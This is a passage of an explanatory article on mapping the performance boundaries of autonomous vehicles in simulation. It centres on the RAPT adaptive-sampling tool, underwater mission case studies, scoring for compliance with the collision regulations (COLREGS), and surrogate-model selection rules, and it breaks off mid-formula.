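# Mapping the performance boundaries of autonomous systems with adaptive sampling

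## What is a performance boundary, and why do testers look for one?

Performance-boundary mapping uses simulation to test autonomous vehicles and other machines steered by software. Engineers run the control software through many simulated missions and look for places where a small change in conditions leads to a different kind of outcome. For example, a vehicle might reach its goal when an obstacle is in one spot but crash when the obstacle is a few metres from there. A performance boundary lies somewhere between those two positions. Nobody can simulate every possible mission, so a search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new batch. This is called adaptive sampling or active learning. Engineers use the resulting map to find faults in the software and to pick the few missions worth trying with a real vehicle.

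Testers use this approach because they can run only a limited number of tests. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes US military test ranges that can run very few live tests of increasingly complex systems. Simulation is far cheaper, but one simulated mission can last several hours, and some control software cannot run faster than real time. The best-documented tool for this approach is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for planning trials of underwater vehicles.

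### One obstacle, four outcomes

In RAPT's simplest demonstration mission, an unmanned underwater vehicle leaves its launch point, travels to a waypoint, and must then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) change only the position of one of the obstacles in the way, a pentagon. With the pentagon at x = 0.80, the vehicle collides. At x = 0.79, it has slightly more room and avoids the collision. It then gives up on the waypoint and heads for the recovery point, because its software estimates that the way round a large obstacle is too long for the energy it has left.

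In this example, the *system under test* is the vehicle's decision-making software together with the simulation in which it runs. Testers treat the pair as a black box, which means they choose the mission settings and observe the results without examining the reasoning in between. Mullins and colleagues chose this approach in 2017 because the main alternative, mathematically checking the software against a specification, needs a complete model of the software, and testers of proprietary systems seldom have one. But the boundary depends on both the software and the simulator, so an error in the simulated currents or sonar can shift it, or create one that no real vehicle would show.

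A *scenario* is one test setting, with a value for every parameter that the tester varies. The *testing space* is the set of all scenarios those parameters and their ranges allow. If only the pentagon moves, the testing space is a two-dimensional map of its possible positions. The 2017 version of the mission had three square obstacles, 400 metres on a side, and each could shift east and north. That makes six parameters, so the testing space had six dimensions.

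A *score* is a measured result of a run. It can be continuous, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, or a yes-or-no answer. The simple mission has two yes-or-no scores, which record whether the vehicle reached the waypoint and whether it reached the recovery point. Together they sort every run into one of four *performance modes*. Each mode is a class of outcomes that the tester treats as one kind of behaviour. Mullins (2018) names the four modes in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, the doctoral dissertation behind most of RAPT's algorithms, as follows:

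| Performance mode | Reached the waypoint | Reached the recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| Total success | yes | yes |
| Mission success only | yes | no |
| Safety success only | no | yes |
| Total failure | no | no |

The move from 0.80 to 0.79 therefore takes the vehicle from total failure to safety success only, meaning that it survives but still fails its mission. The term "performance boundary" covers a change between any two modes, although descriptions usually mention success turning into failure, and many boundaries are of that kind. On the same small map, Mullins also shows a pair of obstacle positions between which total success changes to safety success only. The vehicle returns home in both cases, but in one it never reaches the waypoint.

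A small change in an obstacle's position can abruptly change the outcome because the software's decision has only two possible values. In the 2017 version, the software estimated the distance left to travel and turned the vehicle towards the recovery point as soon as that estimate exceeded what the battery could cover. The estimate may rise gradually as an obstacle is moved across the route, but at some position the decision changes. Mullins and colleagues say they chose a naive algorithm so that the system would have boundaries to find. The mission therefore illustrates the idea well, but it isn't evidence of how often well-designed software behaves this way.

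### The definition in symbols

Mullins writes a scenario as a list of numbers X = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each parameter, and the scores of a run as another list, Y = (y₁, …, yₘ). The system under test is a function F with F(X) = Y. Performance modes divide the set of possible scores into classes so that each run falls into exactly one mode.

For a small distance D, the boundary region between modes a and b contains every scenario in either mode that is less than D away from some scenario in the other. A *boundary pair* is two scenarios that the simulator has run, in different modes and less than D apart, each of which is the nearest neighbour in its mode to the other. The pentagon at 0.80 and at 0.79 is such a pair for any D above 0.01. The search aims to cover as much of the boundary regions as possible, for the smallest possible D, with a fixed number of runs.

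A boundary pair brackets a transition without locating it exactly. If the simulation always gives the same result for the same scenario, the mode must change at least once on the line between the two scenarios, and a further run at 0.795 would halve the gap. With a single parameter, ten halvings would shrink the gap about a thousandfold. Additional parameters make the boundary harder to trace. It is a point with one parameter and a curve with two, but in the six-parameter mission it is a five-dimensional surface, which takes a great many pairs to trace. Even a system with only two modes can have any number of boundaries if its behaviour alternates between them as a parameter grows.

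Whether a change counts as "small" also depends on how each parameter is scaled. RAPT's search rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1 before it measures distances, because obstacle position in metres and start time in hours have no common unit. If a tester doubles the range over which an obstacle may move, a ten-metre shift counts for half as much.

### Why look there?

Mullins argues that testing is ineffective where performance is "constant and known". If the pentagon sits far from any route the vehicle would take, the tester learns almost nothing from one more successful run. Information theory gives a rough measure of this. A run's result carries one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can carry, when the tester thinks success and failure are equally likely. The expected information falls to about 0.08 bits when the tester is 99 per cent sure of success. Likewise, deep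 inside a failure region, the tester learns about as much from the first few collisions with an obstacle as from a thousand.

If testers choose runs without using earlier results, most runs will land away from the boundary. In a square testing space with sides of length 1 and a straight boundary across the middle, about 20 of 1,000 evenly spread runs would fall within 0.01 of the boundary. The other 980 would show that the two halves differ but add little information about where they meet.

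However, the argument depends on the word "known". A region looks stable because all the runs in it so far have had the same outcome, but a small pocket of failure can lie between those runs. A tester who sampled only near boundaries already found would miss the others. RAPT's search therefore also favours areas far from earlier runs, and much of the technical literature is about how to balance exploring those areas with sampling near known boundaries.

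Boundary pairs also help engineers diagnose failures. When a single failure occurs in a scenario where the obstacles, the current and the battery all had unusual values, the engineer has many possible causes to check. Two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes leave fewer, because whatever triggered the change must lie in the small difference between them. Often one scenario shows the intended behaviour and the other shows unintended behaviour. The pair does not identify the faulty line of code, or even prove that there is one, since a vehicle that turns back when its battery is too low to complete the trip is behaving correctly.

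According to Mullins, experts usually write short test missions for live trials by hand, each meant to exercise one behaviour. This works less well when behaviours compete. For example, a vehicle on a covert survey has to surface occasionally for a satellite fix, but it risks detection each time. Testers can't easily predict from separate tests of navigation and concealment which one the vehicle will prioritise in a given situation. They also want to challenge the vehicle without losing it, so they need some idea of how close a planned mission is to causing a collision.

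Testers have also long dealt with the shortage of runs by trying the worst case and inferring that anything milder will go well. This inference requires that difficulty rise steadily in one direction, which may not hold for autonomous software. In the underwater mission, for example, a tester might give the vehicle a weak battery and put a wall of obstacles across its path. The software could calculate early on that the vehicle has too little energy for the trip and bring it safely home. With a fuller battery and a narrow gap between the obstacles, the same software might try the gap and hit something, so the easier scenario would produce the worse result. Mullins notes more generally that failures and boundaries can occur away from worst-case conditions, in places that are not immediately apparent.

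### Other ways to search for failure

Testers can use a simulator for boundary mapping and for several related tasks that are easy to confuse with it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes three of these related tasks. In its notation, x is a sequence of disturbances in the environment, f(x) is the course of events that follows, and ψ is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens.

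Falsification is the search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. One counterexample is enough, such as the collision at 0.80 in the underwater mission. The search usually works towards a crash by minimizing a cost function, such as the distance by which the vehicle misses the obstacle.

Most-likely-failure analysis adds p(x), a model of how probable each disturbance is in the real environment, and looks for the violating x with the largest p(x). The tester wants the failure that the vehicle is most likely to meet, and can ignore bizarre ones. Estimation of failure probability uses the same model to compute a single number,

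P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}],

where the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances as p(x) weights them. Corso and colleagues note that this number matters for acceptance and certification.

Suppose that the vehicle collides only when the pentagon lies between x = 0.795 and x = 0.895. If every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of failure is 10 per cent. If the pentagon represents something that hardly ever drifts into that range, the probability may be one in a million. The boundaries stay at 0.795 and 0.895 in both cases. Mapping them therefore doesn't require p(x), which is useful when nobody knows how often a given arrangement of obstacles and currents will occur. For the same reason, the map doesn't measure risk, and a search for boundaries can use many runs on transitions that a vehicle in service would never come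 near. A failure probability doesn't show where the boundaries are either, since 10 per cent could come from one broad failure region or a hundred narrow ones. Only a complete map combined with a trustworthy p(x) would show both where the vehicle fails and how likely it is to fail, and no search produces a complete map in a space of many parameters.

The methods also differ in what they count as a finding. A vehicle that abandons its waypoint and returns safely has violated no safety property, so a search for collisions would miss the change from total success to safety success only, which may be the most interesting result on the map for someone planning a trial. The disturbances that Corso and colleagues consider can also vary during a run, with an adversary changing the environment at each step, whereas a RAPT tester fixes a scenario's values beforehand. The space of step-by-step disturbances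 is far larger and can contain failures that no fixed setting would produce.

Mullins argues that earlier searches for failures of autonomous vehicles relied on optimisation. He says this approach needs a carefully designed objective function for each system and tends to refine the most extreme case in one region while leaving the rest unexplored. This fairly describes a simple optimiser, but Corso and colleagues point out that a tester can add a coverage term to the objective function so that the search spreads out. RAPT does not need an objective function, but it does require the tester to choose scores.

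### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

RAPT began as a project for the people who run test ranges. Its sponsor was the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon body that *The DoD Test & Evaluation / Science & Technology (T&E/S&T) Program* (Rumford, 2014) calls the steward of the department's test infrastructure. The core of that infrastructure at the time was 23 sites, including the Naval Undersea Warfare Center at Keyport, in Washington State. An APL team under R. Chad Hawthorne developed the tool and installed it at Keyport. Galen Mullins led the work on the algorithms while writing his dissertation at the University of Maryland. The tool was meant to help test engineers understand how a vehicle's software makes its decisions, and then design the final set of field tests. The 2017 trials at Keyport tested a real vehicle in the water on some of the resulting scenarios.

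Mullins describes the workflow in four steps:

1. The test engineer defines the mission. One set of files lists the parameters to vary, with their ranges: obstacle positions, time of day, vehicle settings and so on. Another specifies how to score each run.
2. The simulation framework turns scenarios into files that the simulator can read, sends them in batches to a computing cluster, and collects and scores the results.
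3. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to propose the next batch, and the work returns to step 2 until the budget of runs is spent.
4. A second set of algorithms groups the finished runs into performance modes, finds the boundary pairs between them, and ranks scenarios by their distance from a boundary.

The last step matters because a finished search can hold hundreds of thousands of runs or more, too many for an engineer to watch. Instead, the engineer gets a ranked list of scenarios and a set of boundary pairs for each type of transition. One set might hold cases on the edge between finishing and failing the mission, and another might hold cases on the edge between getting home and running out of battery.

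*Determining Performance of Autonomy Decision-Making Engines*, a patent application by Stankiewicz, Mullins and Hawthorne, covers much of the same material. It claims an adaptive search that uses a surrogate model (a statistical approximation of the software under test that takes little compute to run), followed by clustering on the scores and ranking by distance to a boundary. The inventors foresee using the ranked scenarios to change the software and to test a vehicle in the field. The application is not evidence that anyone has adopted the method.

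Evidence of use after 2017 is harder to find. The fullest account is a 2023 profile of Cara LaPointe, co-director of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology. According to the profile, RAPT was in use and had been used to test whether uncrewed surface vessels comply with the collision regulations, the international rules of the road at sea. The institute had also paid for a graphical interface that helps engineers see where a new version of a vehicle's software outperforms the old one and where it does not. LaPointe also worked at APL, so this account comes from the developer's side, and the profile gives neither the number of users nor their names.

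Other publications are consistent with that account but do not confirm it. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) lists a project on comparing successive versions of autonomy software, co-led by RAPT's Paul Stankiewicz. That project may well have produced the interface, although its description does not mention RAPT. *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* uses adaptive sampling and clustering to evaluate compliance with the collision regulations, and concludes that conventional tests of surface-vessel software do not fully evaluate the range of its behaviour.

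Little public information about RAPT dates from after 2023. APL, the Navy and the Pentagon appear to have published nothing that names it in 2025 or 2026, and it is not publicly known whether Keyport still uses it. APL still works on related problems. In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, Heistand and Payne (2025) ask whether a vessel's current on-water tests went better than those of the previous software version, and propose grading its manoeuvres against a rubric. In an undated job advertisement, APL also sought an engineer for the group that developed RAPT, to build simulation-based test tools for the Navy's autonomous platforms.

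## How do the chosen parameters and scores limit what a search can find?

RAPT searches only within the parameters, ranges and scores the test engineer chose. It can't find a failure that depends on varying something the engineer held fixed or on a value outside the chosen range, and it can't respond to a change that no score measures. Extra runs don't fill these gaps, because they all come from the same testing space.

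Leaving one factor out of a search can hide many failures, as a simulated race in June 2021 illustrates. The race was part of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for driverless racing cars. In qualifying, each car had the track to itself, and the lap times of the best fourteen of the sixteen were within half a second of one another. When the cars raced together, the organisers disqualified twelve of the sixteen teams for crashing into another car or the wall. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) cites the episode as a reason to be suspicious of overtaking software. Simulating the solo lap could not have revealed crashes that require a second car, however many times a tester repeated it or varied the road surface.

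### A mission with eighteen parameters

For RAPT's main case study, Mullins used a mission that test engineers at Keyport helped design. The underwater vehicle works in a square of sea three kilometres on a side. It has to hold position in three mission areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, and return to a recovery point, all within an overall time limit. It fails on safety if it hits an obstacle, leaves the square or enters a no-go area. The tidal current reaches 3 metres per second, which is also the vehicle's top speed, so the mission's start time matters a great deal.

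Eighteen numbers define a scenario. For the field trials of November 2017 the team cut them to thirteen:

| What varies | Parameters | Range in the 18-parameter mission | In the 13-parameter mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 1 | Midnight to noon | Kept |
| Transmission window (opening time, length) | 2 | Opens 30–60 minutes after the start, lasts 30–60 minutes | Kept |
| Centre of the transmission area | 2 | Western half of the square | Kept |
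| Centre of the no-go area | 2 | South-eastern quarter | Kept |
| Positions of three minor obstacles | 6 | Anywhere in the square | Dropped |
| Positions of two long barriers | 4 | Within 400 metres of the north–south centreline | Kept, but as no-go areas |
| Order of the mission areas | 1 | Every possible order | Kept |
| Starting battery charge | 1 | Not varied | Added |

A search can find some boundaries only if the engineers vary a parameter that few people would think of as a hazard. In one boundary pair, the vehicle fails to find a way past the barriers in both scenarios and leaves to transmit. In the first scenario, it fails the mission but gets home safely. In the second, the transmission window is shorter, so the vehicle stops trying to pass the barriers sooner and has enough fuel left to complete the mission. It then runs short of time and fuel, and its software sends it home through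 the no-go area. Mullins attributes the difference to the timing of the window, so a search with a fixed window could not have found this pair.

It would be natural to vary everything, then, but each added parameter makes the space harder to cover. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing*, gauge the size of a testing space by counting the points of a grid,

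T = (1/δ + 1)ᵖ,

where p is the number of parameters and δ is the spacing of the grid as a fraction of each range. With δ = 0.5, every parameter takes only its lowest, middle and highest value. Even this crude grid has about 387 million points in eighteen dimensions, and the 850,000 usable runs that Mullins got from a space-filling design come to 0.2 per cent of that number. In thirteen dimensions the grid has 1.6 million points.

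Parameters that have no effect also reduce the search's precision, the share of runs that fall close to a true boundary. Mullins added up to ten such parameters to a test function with three inputs. With 10,000 runs, RAPT's basic search lost about 90 per cent of its precision and did little better than evenly spread runs. A version that gives less weight to unimportant parameters lost about 15 per cent.

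### What an average can hide

The team had good reason to simplify the mission. They ran a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each parameter contributes to differences in outcome across all runs. According to Mullins, the minor obstacles did not change the vehicle's behaviour "frequently enough" to justify six parameters.

An importance score averaged over the whole space can barely distinguish a parameter that never matters from one that decides the outcome in a small part of the space. A minor obstacle, for example, is a triangle 50 metres on a side in nine square kilometres of water, and in most scenarios the vehicle never goes near it. If it changed the outcome in one scenario out of 500, its average importance would be close to zero, but it would still decide 1,700 outcomes across 850,000 runs, perhaps those in which it blocks the only gap that the barriers leave open. A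 tester who drops a parameter can check for this with fairly little extra simulation, by varying it again around a few scenarios that already lie on a boundary.

A sensitivity analysis can't rank a parameter that never varies, so the team couldn't measure the effect of battery charge from the 18-parameter data. Once they varied it, charge proved to be one of the two main influences on whether the vehicle completed its mission, along with the timing of the transmission window. Above 16 per cent charge, the vehicle nearly always succeeded unless the window closed before it could get there. If the team had tested only charges of 20 per cent or more, they would probably have concluded that the battery hardly mattered.

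A parameter's importance can also change when the rest of the mission changes. Mullins describes the 18-parameter mission as highly sensitive to the order of the mission areas, but uses that order as an example of a weak influence in the 13-parameter mission. This is probably because the team had moved everything closer together to keep each trial under 30 minutes on the water, so a bad order no longer affected the vehicle's performance much.

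The team made some changes for practical reasons rather than because of sensitivity. They could not put large obstacles in the water at Keyport, and the vehicle had no sonar to detect them. They therefore turned the barriers into no-go areas and gave the software a simulated sonar that could detect them. This made the trials possible, but no trial could reveal a fault in how the software handles real sonar data.

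### Ranges, invalid scenarios and distances

The ranges in the table concentrate the runs where the engineers expected trouble. For instance, the barriers always stand near the north–south centreline. With these ranges, no run of the 18-parameter mission tests a no-go area in the north.

A program can sometimes set such limits. Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, look for difficult traffic situations by varying the positions, speeds and accelerations of other cars. They compute the area that the tested car could still reach without a collision, and remove starting positions from which another car could never enter that area. This keeps every starting position from which another car could get in the way, but it could remove a harmless car that faulty software would brake for. Similarly, Bolbot and colleagues discard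 ship encounters that their rules class as safe, and acknowledge that this can miss cases where software overreacts to harmless traffic.

Invalid combinations of settings also leave holes inside the ranges. Mullins submitted a million evenly spread scenarios and discarded about 150,000 because their settings clashed, for example by placing an obstacle on top of the recovery point. On a map of where no-go areas caused collisions in the 13-parameter mission, the spots directly over the waypoints look safer than their surroundings only because the team had ruled those positions out. Deciding what counts as invalid also takes judgement, since a real boat could anchor over the recovery point and a range operator might well want to know what the vehicle would do. Klischat and Althoff repair clashes where they can. If two of the other cars would hit each other, their program shifts the scenario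 to the nearest one in which they don't.

The number of parameters also affects what counts as a small change, because slight differences add up even after rescaling. Two scenarios that differ by 5 per cent of the range in all eighteen parameters are 0.05 × √18 ≈ 0.21 apart. Two that differ in only one parameter, by 21 per cent of its range, are about as far apart, but they are much more useful to an engineer, who can see which parameter made the difference.

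Mullins reports that in the 18-parameter mission, a distance of 0.01 corresponded to 27 minutes of start time or 457 metres of obstacle position, so two scenarios that count as neighbours may look quite different on a chart. Rescaling alone would give about 7 minutes and at most 30 metres, so the distances presumably also include a weighting by importance.

### A fixed setting or a sequence of events

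RAPT fixes each scenario before the run starts, so its testing space excludes failures that require a well-timed event, such as another vessel slowing down just as the vehicle commits to passing it.

Bak and colleagues instead fixed the track and both cars' starting positions, and varied only the opponent's speed. In each second of simulated time, the opponent drove either 20 per cent slower or 20 per cent faster than its software commanded. A minute of racing therefore has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion billion.

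The search tracks only two numbers: how far the tested car has travelled round the track and how far ahead the opponent is. It picks a random pair of values, finds the closest moment already simulated, restores the simulator to that moment, and runs one more second with each option. For one driving program, which steers towards the widest gap in its laser scan, this search found 52 distinct crashes, while random choices found 21. These counts depend on clustering crashes by their location on the track, so two different errors at the same bend may count as one. The method also needs a simulator that can save and reload its state, and the results apply to a single starting position.

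### The score tree

RAPT organises the results of each underwater mission run in a four-level *score tree*. The bottom level holds 66 continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint or the time spent in a mission area. Thresholds turn these into sub-scores like "reached waypoint 1", and logical rules combine the sub-scores level by level into yes-or-no results for mission success and safety success. Mission success requires success with the waypoints, the tasks and the transmission. Safety success requires that the vehicle reach the recovery point and stay clear of obstacles and no-go areas.

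Each "and" in the tree loses information. Suppose a mission requires two tasks, and the vehicle completes only the first in one scenario and only the second in a neighbouring one. The vehicle's behaviour has changed, but the mission score is "no" both times. Mullins uses the term *sub-boundary* for a transition like this inside a region where the overall result stays the same.

Mullins found a case like this in a study of 40,000 scenarios with five varying parameters. The simulated tide peaks between two and three in the morning, and on missions that start around then, the vehicle turns back early because its software calculates that it lacks the fuel to go on. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area jumps at those start times, but the yes-or-no mission score barely changes. At other hours the vehicle gets as far as the survey area but may miss it through navigation error, and a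 near miss counts as the same "no" as turning back.

A yes-or-no score can also create a boundary where the vehicle's decisions don't change. If the vehicle follows almost the same path in two runs but clips the corner of a no-go area in only one, only the safety score changes. In the data for the 13-parameter mission, most of the pairs on the boundary between safety success and safety failure were of this type.

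Mullins and colleagues warn against searching on all 66 measurements at once. Using more scores makes the search more likely to find every boundary, but it also dilutes the search. Two yes-or-no scores give four performance modes and six possible boundaries between them. The six sub-scores on the next level of the tree give up to 64 modes and 2,016 possible boundaries. Even if most of those combinations never occur, the same number of runs has to cover many more boundaries.

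Mullins tested the searches on an artificial system made of four separate functions, each with two inputs of its own. The basic search found boundaries well when it looked at one function at a time, but much less well as the number of functions grew. The version that weights parameters by importance also got worse, though it still beat evenly spread runs.

The team's answer is to search on the few top-level scores, save all the others, and examine them afterwards. If a sub-boundary looks interesting, the engineer runs a second search on its sub-scores. This is sensible, but the first search concentrates its runs where overall success or failure changes and leaves few in the regions between. The engineer may never notice a sub-boundary that falls in one of those gaps, and so would not run the second search.

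The rule for ending a run affects the scores. In the 18-parameter mission, a collision with an obstacle stopped the simulation, so a vehicle that hit something before finishing its tasks also failed the mission. In the 13-parameter version, the vehicle could enter a no-go area and continue, and 93 per cent of runs completed the mission objectives although 57 per cent broke a safety rule. Mullins attributes the high success rate to the smaller operating area, but letting runs continue probably contributed.

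### Testing boats against the rules of the road

The same issues arise in APL's work on surface vessels, where the scores are harder to define. The collision regulations (COLREGS) specify when a vessel should give way or hold its course, but they leave much to the judgement of experienced sailors. *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* found conventional tests incomplete. Stankiewicz (2022) describes a study of this kind in detail in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*.

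The system under test was navigation software for a 29-foot inflatable boat that heads due north at 6 metres per second. In the smallest testing space, three parameters set one other vessel's heading, speed (up to 16 metres per second) and sideways offset (up to 200 metres). A five-parameter space adds how close to the boat's destination the encounter happens and how much room the other vessel tries to keep. A seven-parameter space has two other vessels. For comparison, a group of experts and former ship captains wrote 64 standard encounters by hand.

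Stankiewicz plotted these 64 against 3,000 adaptively chosen runs in the three-parameter space. The 64 covered only a small part of the space and revealed little about where the software did badly. The software's worst failures occurred when a fast vessel ignored the rules and overtook the boat on a nearly parallel course. In that situation, the boat has to hold its course until the other vessel is clearly not going to give way. It then swerves to port, slightly across the other vessel's bow, and the two pass too close.

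The comparison is less damning than it sounds because it sets 3,000 runs against 64, and any 64 points would look sparse on that plot. Hand-written suites can also include conditions that the search had no parameter for. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, has proposed a standard test of 80 simulator scenarios, with separate sections for restricted visibility and coastal waters. None of the 3,000 adaptive runs could have involved either. Stankiewicz himself says that a full test suite would need more testing spaces for fixed obstacles and environmental effects.

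His results also show how much the verdict on a single piece of software depends on the testing space:

| Testing space | Runs | Share of the space scoring below 0.9 | Lowest score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other vessel, 3 parameters | 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.71 | None |
| One other vessel, 5 parameters | 7,000 | 10.5% | 0.59 | None |
| Two other vessels, 7 parameters | 14,000 | 8.2% | 0.13 | Some |

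A tester who stopped at five parameters would have reported that the boat never collides. The other columns need more careful reading because each percentage refers to a different space, and the scoring of COLREGS compliance changes when there are two other vessels. In the smallest space, the other vessel holds its course and speed, while in the larger ones, other vessels try to avoid a collision by a fixed method. None of the three spaces includes a vessel that turns the wrong way at the last moment.

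Rescaling the headings is another weak point. Stankiewicz groups failures by a weighted straight-line distance between scenarios. Headings of 1 and 359 degrees differ by only 2 degrees, but rescaling puts them at opposite ends of the axis. If zero means a parallel course, this splits the overtaking failures, and the clustering could report one failure region as two.

The search itself follows a single score,

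Y = (Y_M + 15Y_S + 3Y_C) / 19,

which combines sub-scores from 0 to 1 for the mission, safety and COLREGS compliance. A run counts as a failure if Y is below 0.9. With these weights, a boat that is perfectly safe and obeys every rule scores at least 18/19, or about 0.95, however far it wanders from its route. Needless detours can therefore never show up as failures on their own. If the other two scores are perfect, the COLREGS score can drop to about 0.37 before the run counts as a failure. An engineer can still inspect the sub-scores afterwards, but the search will not have gone looking for such cases.

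With several vessels, it isn't even clear what compliance means. Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov, in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, give the example of three vessels that approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart. Each has to give way to the vessel on its starboard bow while holding its course for the one on its port bow, and it can't do both. They propose to score how well a vessel keeps the risk of collision down:

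S = J_M [1 + 0.75(2J_C − 1)(1 − J_M)].

Here J_M is one minus the highest risk during the encounter, and J_C is one minus the average risk as a fraction of that peak. A brief danger therefore lowers the score less than a long one. In the three-vessel example, ideal manoeuvring scored 0.99, and a planner that rules out speeds and headings that lead to a collision scored 0.78. However, the risk values depend on zones drawn around each vessel, and Stankiewicz and colleagues set the size of one zone arbitrarily, based on the size of the vessels. A different zone size would move any boundary in the score.

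Johns Hopkins APL is also developing a Performance Analysis Toolset, which uses such metrics to assess uncrewed vessels in COLREGS encounters. Every such scheme leaves something out. Heistand and Payne assume that a vessel's speed is safe when the encounter begins, and leave last-moment emergency manoeuvres to a separate evaluation. They also exclude Rules 19 to 37, including those on lights and sound signals, so their score would not guide a search towards cases where a vessel ignores another's horn.

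### Scenarios learned from recorded traffic

People chose the parameters in all these studies. A generative model could instead learn from recorded traffic what encounters look like, and the search could vary the model's internal variables rather than headings and offsets. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) proposes a generative framework for testing autonomous ships and argues that, with existing methods, it is still hard to generate many varied and dangerous encounters while preserving the character of real traffic.

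There seems to be little published evidence on whether learned scenarios reveal boundaries that hand-chosen parameters miss. A fair test would give both approaches the same software, scores and number of runs. Unlike a change in heading or offset, a small step in a model's internal variables may alter several things about an encounter at once, and an engineer who finds a boundary pair would then struggle to say what caused the transition.

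Recorded traffic also has gaps. Most of it comes from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their position by transponder. Bolbot and colleagues point out that these records miss ships that have switched their transponders off, small pleasure boats that don't have to carry one, and floating objects other than ships and buoys. A model trained on such records would have no examples of kayaks, so a search through its scenarios would be unlikely to produce one.

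## How does RAPT choose the next simulation?

RAPT chooses its simulations in batches. After each batch it looks at a large set of untried scenarios, estimates how close each one lies to a performance boundary and how far it is from earlier runs, and simulates the most promising ones. Mullins sets out the loop as follows:

1. The tester fixes the total number of runs, N, and the number in each batch, L. The program draws the first L scenarios at random from the testing space.
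2. A computing cluster simulates the batch, and the program scores every run.
3. The program fits a surrogate model to all the results so far.
4. It draws a fresh set of random candidate scenarios, more than L of them.
5. A selection rule uses the surrogate model to give each candidate a number, M.
6. The L candidates with the highest M become the next batch. The loop returns to step 2 until the N runs are spent.

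Steps 4 and 5 are fast because the program only evaluates a formula for each candidate, whereas a simulation can take hours. For the 18-parameter mission, Mullins submitted a million runs in batches of 10,000, so the program could change where it sampled about a hundred times.

The batch size is a compromise, because smaller batches would put new results to use sooner but leave much of a large cluster idle. Since the program ranks a whole batch on the same information, two nearly identical candidates can both come near the top, even though the second would add little once the first had run. Drawing the candidates at random limits this problem, because near-duplicates are rare in a space of many parameters. But it also limits how close the search can get to a boundary, since the program can only pick from the candidates it drew.

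### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

RAPT's first surrogate model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar scenarios tend to have similar scores. To predict the score of an untried scenario, it combines the scores of earlier runs, generally giving the most weight to the nearest ones. It also gives a standard deviation, which estimates how far off the prediction may be. The standard deviation is close to zero beside an earlier run and grows with distance from the earlier runs.

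In symbols, let **y** be the list of known scores. Let K be a table of covariances, numbers that are high for two scenarios close together and fall towards zero as they move apart. K covers every pair of earlier runs, and the list **k** covers the candidate paired with each earlier run. The predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ are then

μ = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y** and σ² = k₀ − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**,

where k₀ is the variance the model would assign to the candidate if there were no runs at all. The known scores appear only in the formula for μ. Once the covariances are fixed, σ depends on where the earlier runs lie and not on how they turned out. A search that always chose the candidate with the largest σ would therefore end up spreading its runs evenly, as Mullins and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

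To draw the search towards boundaries, they multiplied the uncertainty by the steepness of the prediction. In the notation of the dissertation, the rule is

M = |∇μ|ᵍ × σᵛ.

The gradient ∇μ measures how quickly the predicted score changes as the parameters change. It is large where the model predicts success and failure close together. The exponents g and v set how much each factor counts.

Suppose one candidate lies on a steep but well-sampled slope, with a gradient of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Another lies in a flatter, emptier area, with a gradient of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With g = v = 1, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, so the search further refines the well-sampled slope. With g = 1 and v = 2, the scores become 0.01 and 0.05, and the search moves to the emptier area. Only the ratio of g to v affects the ranking. For example, setting both to 2 instead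 of 1 squares every M without changing the order.

A Gaussian process is not well suited to yes-or-no scores. The usual covariance functions produce smooth predictions, so the model predicts a gradual change where the vehicle's result jumps. This does little harm to the ranking, because the prediction is still steeper there than in the surrounding area. A more serious problem is that a standard Gaussian process assumes that scores vary at about the same rate everywhere, whereas a mission's outcome may be the same across most of the testing space and change abruptly in a few narrow strips. In 2017 the team wanted to try covariance functions that could vary from place to place, and to speed up the method by fitting local models.

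### Comparing neighbouring runs

The team instead adopted a much simpler surrogate. The nearest-neighbour density and variance rule, or NNDV, finds the k earlier runs closest to a candidate and calculates two things: how much their scores differ, σₖ, and their average distance from the candidate, dₖ. It then multiplies them in the same way:

M = (σₖ)ᵍ × (dₖ)ᵛ.

If the neighbours' results differ, a boundary probably passes nearby. If the neighbours are far away, nobody has looked closely yet.

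For a continuous score, σₖ comes from the ordinary variance. Performance modes need a different measure because they have no natural order. If a program numbered the four modes from 1 to 4 and took the variance, it would treat a change from mode 1 to mode 4 as larger than a change from mode 1 to mode 2, merely because of the numbering. Mullins therefore uses "unalikeability", the share of pairs of neighbours that are in different modes:

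u = (number of ordered pairs in different modes) / (n² − n),

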